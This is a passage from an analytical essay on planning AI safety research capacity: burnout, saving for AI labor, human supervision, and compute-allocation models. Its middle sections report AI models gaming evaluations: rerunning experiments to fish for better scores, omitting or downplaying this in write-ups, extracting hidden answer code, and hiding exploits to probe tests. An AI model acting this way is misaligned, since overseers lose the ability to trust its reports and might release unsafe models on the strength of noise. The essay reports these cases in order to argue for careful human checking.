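| 0.13 (Greenblatt) | 2.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 0.4 (Lifland and colleagues) | 5.5 percent | 1.0 percent |

On Ord's forecast, almost any risk of burnout makes the sprint a mistake. Even at a hazard rate of 0.4, the sprint has to be fairly safe, because there is an 82 percent chance that the deadline will not have arrived when the six months are over. If the team keeps sprinting, there is a 45 percent chance that the deadline still will not have arrived after two years, by which time the team's members may be exhausted or gone. If the whole field sprints on the same forecast, everyone will be tired at the same time.

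The table treats all hours of research before the deadline as equally valuable. If an hour during the sprint is worth three times as much as a later one, the acceptable risk triples. At a hazard rate of 0.4, it then reaches 16 percent using the call center figure, but only about 3 percent using the munitions figure. A researcher who thinks a sprint is worthwhile therefore has to believe both that the deadline is close and that long hours produce more research.

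Even with a known date, she should not work as many hours as she can stand. Among the munitions workers, hours beyond about 63 a week added nothing to output, and giving up the weekly day of rest lowered it. Tired researchers can also make mistakes that take others time to find, and a count of shells or phone calls would not capture that lost time.

A team can often do more by changing what it works on. Suppose it spends 30 percent of its time on recruiting, mentoring and maintaining its tools. If it stops all three, it can do 43 percent more direct research in the same 49-hour week. That is a larger gain than an extra 11 hours would bring, even using the call center figure. If the deadline turns out to be years away, the field will have fewer newcomers and more broken software, but its experienced people will still be there to resume training others.

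## How AI systems that do research change the return on human capacity

A donor who saves money today cannot be sure of hiring human researchers with it in ten years, because someone must have trained them by then. If AI systems become able to do safety research, she can save her money and buy their work once the threat is clearer. A researcher still cannot save an idle hour, but she can use it for paid work, invest her earnings, and later buy research from AI systems. People could then store research labor indirectly, as money or as computing power reserved in advance.

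Suppose an hour of AI research as good as an experienced human's costs $100 today, and the price halves every year. At a 5 percent return, $100 saved for three years buys 9.3 hours. After allowing for the chance that the deadline arrives first, that is worth 8.1 hours at Ord's hazard rate of 0.045, and 2.8 hours at 0.4, the rate implied by the forecast of Lifland and colleagues.

The same prospect makes training look worse, because AI may replace a trainee before her work makes up for the time spent teaching her. The mentoring project that used 1,000 hours of experienced people's time returned nearly 2,900 hours at Ord's rate. If there is also a 50 percent chance that AI takes over the trainee's work within three and a half years (a rate of 0.2 a year), the return falls to about 985 hours, slightly less than the time put in.

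That calculation treats her replacement and the deadline as unrelated. An AI system that can replace a safety researcher can probably also replace the people who make AI more capable, so the deadline may follow soon. If AI always replaced her exactly one year before the deadline, the project's return would fall by only 4 percent at Ord's rate, and by 33 percent at a rate of 0.4. Replacement ruins the investment only if it comes long before the deadline. Saving money for AI labor requires the same long gap, because the money has to buy useful research during that time.

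### What a donor who waits has to assume

Waiting for AI labor works only if four conditions hold. AI must be able to do the work that reduces the risk, including deciding what to study. The donor must be able to buy enough AI labor when she needs it. Someone must be able to tell whether the results are right. And enough time must remain for developers or governments to use the results.

The hazard rate already covers part of the last premise. If the donor gives each of the other three a 75 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all three hold is 42 percent. Her $100 is then worth 3.4 hours at Ord's rate and 1.2 hours at a rate of 0.4, so she gains very little by waiting if the shorter forecast is right.

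Buying the labor could be difficult if everyone wants it at once. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that demand for computing power has historically exceeded supply. The company buys most of its own under multi-year commitments that begin well before it uses the chips. A donor who tries to buy in the final year may find that others have already reserved the capacity. She could reserve some herself, but would have to decide early how much she will need. An AI company might also keep its strongest models for its own work.

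An AI company can reserve compute for safety more easily than an outsider can. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to research on aligning superintelligent AI. Gan reports that safety used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. A pledge saves research labor for later only if the company keeps it when the chips will also be very valuable for building the next model.

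### Substitutes and complements

Two kinds of labor are *substitutes* if more of one makes the other less valuable, and *complements* if it makes the other more valuable. In the case for waiting, AI labor is a substitute for human labor. The opposing case is that trained people, evaluations and datasets will become more valuable, because somebody has to direct AI systems and check what they produce.

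Suppose a team of ten researchers works 18,000 hours a year and can afford 200,000 hours of AI labor. If an AI-hour is as good as a human hour and needs no supervision, the team gets 218,000 hours of research. Training an eleventh researcher would have raised the team's output by 10 percent before AI, but now raises it by only 0.8 percent.

Now suppose AI research is worthless until a human has chosen the task and checked the result. The effect of an eleventh researcher then depends on how long choosing and checking take.

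| Human time needed for each AI-hour | AI-hours the team uses | Hours an eleventh researcher adds | Increase in total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0 | 1,800 | 10 percent |
| 30 minutes | 36,000 | 3,600 | 10 percent |
| 6 minutes | 180,000 | 18,000 | 10 percent |
| 3 minutes | 200,000 | 1,800 | 0.9 percent |

In the first row, supervising the AI takes longer than doing the work, so the team doesn't use it. As supervision gets quicker, each researcher can use more AI labor, and when it takes six minutes, an eleventh researcher adds ten times as much as she could alone. When it takes three minutes, the team can already supervise all the AI labor it has, so she adds only her own work.

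Improvements in AI first raise the value of a trained researcher and then lower it. Someone who trains researchers today is betting that they will be ready while human supervision still limits how much research gets done.

The last column weakens the opposing case a little. If each doubling of research adds the same value, a 10 percent increase is worth the same whether it comes from 1,800 hours or 18,000. Complementary AI labor then leaves the value of an extra researcher unchanged, while AI labor that needs almost no supervision removes more than nine tenths of that value.

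### What AI systems can do so far

AI labor is improving very quickly at work whose answers a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports the latest results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have done, and measures each task by how long the people took. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

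In March 2025, AI models could complete half of the tasks that take a person about an hour. This time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend continued, a model would complete half of all such tasks that take a person a working year by about September 2028, when a student who starts a doctorate now would still be in the middle of it.

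Measurement error is unlikely to change that date much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would move the date by about four months at the present pace.

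A greater uncertainty is how much of safety research resembles these tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR also gave models work that depends on judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The designs are improving, however, and METR rates the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar," whereas a year ago models were clearly below it.

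These results support the premise that AI can do the relevant work when that work is engineering, but for now they count against it when the task is deciding what would make a good test. A field with ample AI labor today would still need people to design its evaluations.

Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. People may therefore keep an advantage longest where feedback is slow, as it is in much of the work on risks from systems that do not exist yet.

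Models also struggle to carry a whole project from idea to result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, without internet access. Each model had to invent a training technique that improved on a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

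GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Newer models, which had probably learned about the human technique in training, still did not fully match it, so the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea as well as in having one. These results cover a single research problem. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

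Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

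Another team could expose the false gain by rerunning the method, but it would have to use its own time and compute. Owen and Bye concluded that a human would need to check all of the AI's research carefully. In a safety project, the consequences could be worse than a wasted experiment, because a developer might release a model based on a result that was only noise.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would have to pass.

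Epoch AI's test and METR's evaluation are too few to give a general failure rate for research done by AI. But they suggest that the premise about trust is currently the weakest of the four, and that human checking is still the limit on how much of this research anyone can use.

Evidence about how much time remains is harder to interpret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

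If AI progress doubles in speed, a two-year window for useful safety research before the deadline shrinks to one year. AI also speeds up the safety research, but the people who have to read and check the results do not work twice as fast. As AI gets better at research, a donor may have less time to spend the money she saved for safety work.

### How safety knowledge builds and fades

In two papers, the economist Li Gan examines when a company should put compute into safety research during a short and dangerous period of AI progress. The period begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Safety research in these models uses compute but no stock of trained researchers, so the models suit a world in which AI does most of the work.

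Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger from every later model. The monthly hazard of losing control of AI is whatever it would have been without safety research, multiplied by *e*^(−*S*). Adding 0.69 to *S* therefore cuts it in half. (This is the hazard of a catastrophe, while *h* elsewhere is the hazard of the deadline.) Knowledge grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *σy*,

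where *σ* is what a month of research adds at the company's usual share of compute and *y* depends on the share it actually uses. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. A company that moves from the usual 5 percent to 100 percent multiplies its safety compute by 20, but learns only 0.5 + 0.5 × √20, or 2.74, times as fast.

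Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. Compute doubles every six months, with half going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. *σ* is chosen so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

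The AI Futures Project's judgments imply that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and a year of it removes 64 percent. Nobody has measured how productive this research is. Anyone who thinks it is much less effective should expect smaller benefits from every plan in the two papers.

In the main version of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, knowledge never fades. Suppose the company cuts the total value of its services to customers by 11.5 percent over 18 months and spends the freed compute on safety. If it raises safety's share of compute to a constant 14.8 percent, the modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. If it instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and cuts that share to 5 percent by about month 15, the chance falls to 51.0 percent for the same loss of services.

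Starting early works better because early knowledge can reduce nearly all of the danger, while knowledge from month 15 can reduce only what is left. Customers also lose less by giving up compute at the start, when models are weaker and there is less compute to give up. Gan calculates that starting later can work better only if safety research becomes more than 3.16 times as productive over the period.

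That threshold assumes that learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety rather than the amount, so a company gains nothing from having eight times as many chips at the end. If safety research also improved with the amount of compute, one of the main reasons for starting early would disappear.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, allows knowledge to fade. Let *C* be the capability of the company's best model, running from zero at the start of the period to one at the end. Then

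d*S*/d*t* = *σy* − *φS* × d*C*/d*t*,

where *φ* measures how much knowledge is lost as models change. If *φ* is 0.69, half of what the company knows at the start still applies at the end.

In Gan's model, knowledge fades only when AI becomes more capable, so a pause in AI development preserves everything the company has learned. In Cook and Corlouer's model, knowledge fades by 3 percent a year whatever AI developers do, so it would keep fading during a pause. Gan's assumption seems more realistic for research on particular AI models, though people would still leave or forget things during a pause.

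The paper then examines when the company should stop capability research for 12 months and move that compute to safety. The extra compute lets the company learn 2.16 times as fast as usual. An earlier pause protects against more of the danger, but a later one lets the company study more advanced models and leaves less time for the knowledge to fade.

| How productive safety research is at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
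|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a real difference only in the last row, where productivity triples and knowledge fades. The rise in productivity isn't enough by itself, because the company would face the dangers of the first months without the extra protection and spend the pause with a more dangerous model already in use. If knowledge fades but productivity stays the same, waiting two months gains 0.03 percentage points. With both, waiting nine months lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three extra points, which is small next to the 45 points the company gains by pausing at all.

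A donor deciding in 2026 is in a different position from this company. If there is little danger before the period begins, she loses no protection by saving until then, so higher productivity could justify the delay even if early knowledge would last. But she can't leave everything to the end. In Gan's model, a company that has skipped a year of ordinary safety research needs 4.4 months to catch up, even if it uses all its compute.

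For the same reason, a rule that limits danger may require starting safety research early. Gan considers a hazard ceiling of about 5 percent a month. Without safety research, the final model would exceed it by a factor of 57. Bringing the model under the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months with every chip working on safety, and at least 34.4 if research is half as productive as Gan assumes. Saved money cannot shorten this time, because *y* cannot exceed 2.74.

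More time would help both donors who save and donors who spend early. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), three competing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, but a common rule on research spending that served their joint interests would stretch it to 69 months. A planner who expects such a rule has more reason both to save money for AI labor and to train people who can supervise it.

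### How each kind of capacity fares

Cheap AI labor lowers the return on recruiting people who need long preparation. With 10 percent attrition and Ord's hazard rate, someone who starts research at once can expect 6.9 useful years, and a student who needs three more years of study can expect 4.5. If AI also replaces people at a rate of 0.2 a year, these figures fall to 2.9 and 1.0, and the student loses more than three quarters of her expected useful years.

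The return may rise for people who can soon direct and check AI research. If supervising an hour of AI work takes 30 minutes, a recruit adds twice as many hours as she could work herself. A recruiter might therefore spend less time on undergraduates and more on experienced scientists from nearby fields, who already know how to tell a real result from a lucky one. They still face the pivot penalty, but AI models may reduce it by helping them learn the new subject.

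AI saves mentors time because trainees can ask a model many of the questions they would once have asked their mentor. But if a mentor could use an hour to direct ten hours of AI research, each hour she still spends teaching displaces ten times as much research as before.

The fellow who took 60 hours of a mentor's time returned the equivalent of about 750 mentor hours at Ord's rate and 430 at a rate of 0.13. With AI, the mentor could now do 600 hours' worth of research in those 60 hours. If the fellow learns only to do research without AI, training her is still worthwhile at Ord's rate, but no longer at 0.13. If she learns to direct AI as well as a typical fellow does research, her output also rises tenfold, and the return on training her is the same as before. Mentors should therefore teach AI supervision early in the program, using AI-written results that contain known mistakes.

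Skills lose value at very different speeds. An engineer's ability to write experimental code is losing value quickly. METR's results suggest that the ability to design evaluations will hold its value longer, though perhaps not much longer.

AI may also change how people acquire skill. A researcher who directs AI systems sees the results of many more experiments. If she saw ten times as many and learned as much from each as from one she had run herself, an 80 percent learning curve would roughly double her output per hour. If she learned nothing from results she only read, she would gain no experience. The real effect is presumably in between. A team could test this by having some beginners run their own experiments for a few months before they supervise any. A field that gives all its beginners' work to AI could run short of people able to check that work.

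AI lowers the return on tools that save people routine effort. The shared library in the earlier example saved each of 200 researchers 20 hours a year. If AI could write the same code for them, and the library then saved each researcher only two hours, the total saving would be 400 hours, which is less than the library's 1,000 hours of upkeep.

Tools for checking AI research become more valuable while human supervision time limits how much AI research a team can use. Suppose the team of ten needs 30 minutes to supervise each AI-hour and builds a set of tests that cuts this to 15. It can then use 72,000 AI-hours a year instead of 36,000, the same gain as hiring ten more researchers. A collection of old experiments with known outcomes could reduce supervision time in this way, as could records of how earlier models cheated.

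Halving supervision time frees far fewer hours once supervision takes only three minutes. The gain is then 5,000 hours, or 2.4 percent of the team's total research. Tests also lose value as models learn to pass them without doing the work, just as benchmarks lose value when models become too capable for them. Test builders should keep some of the answers where the models cannot find them, and expect to write new tests.
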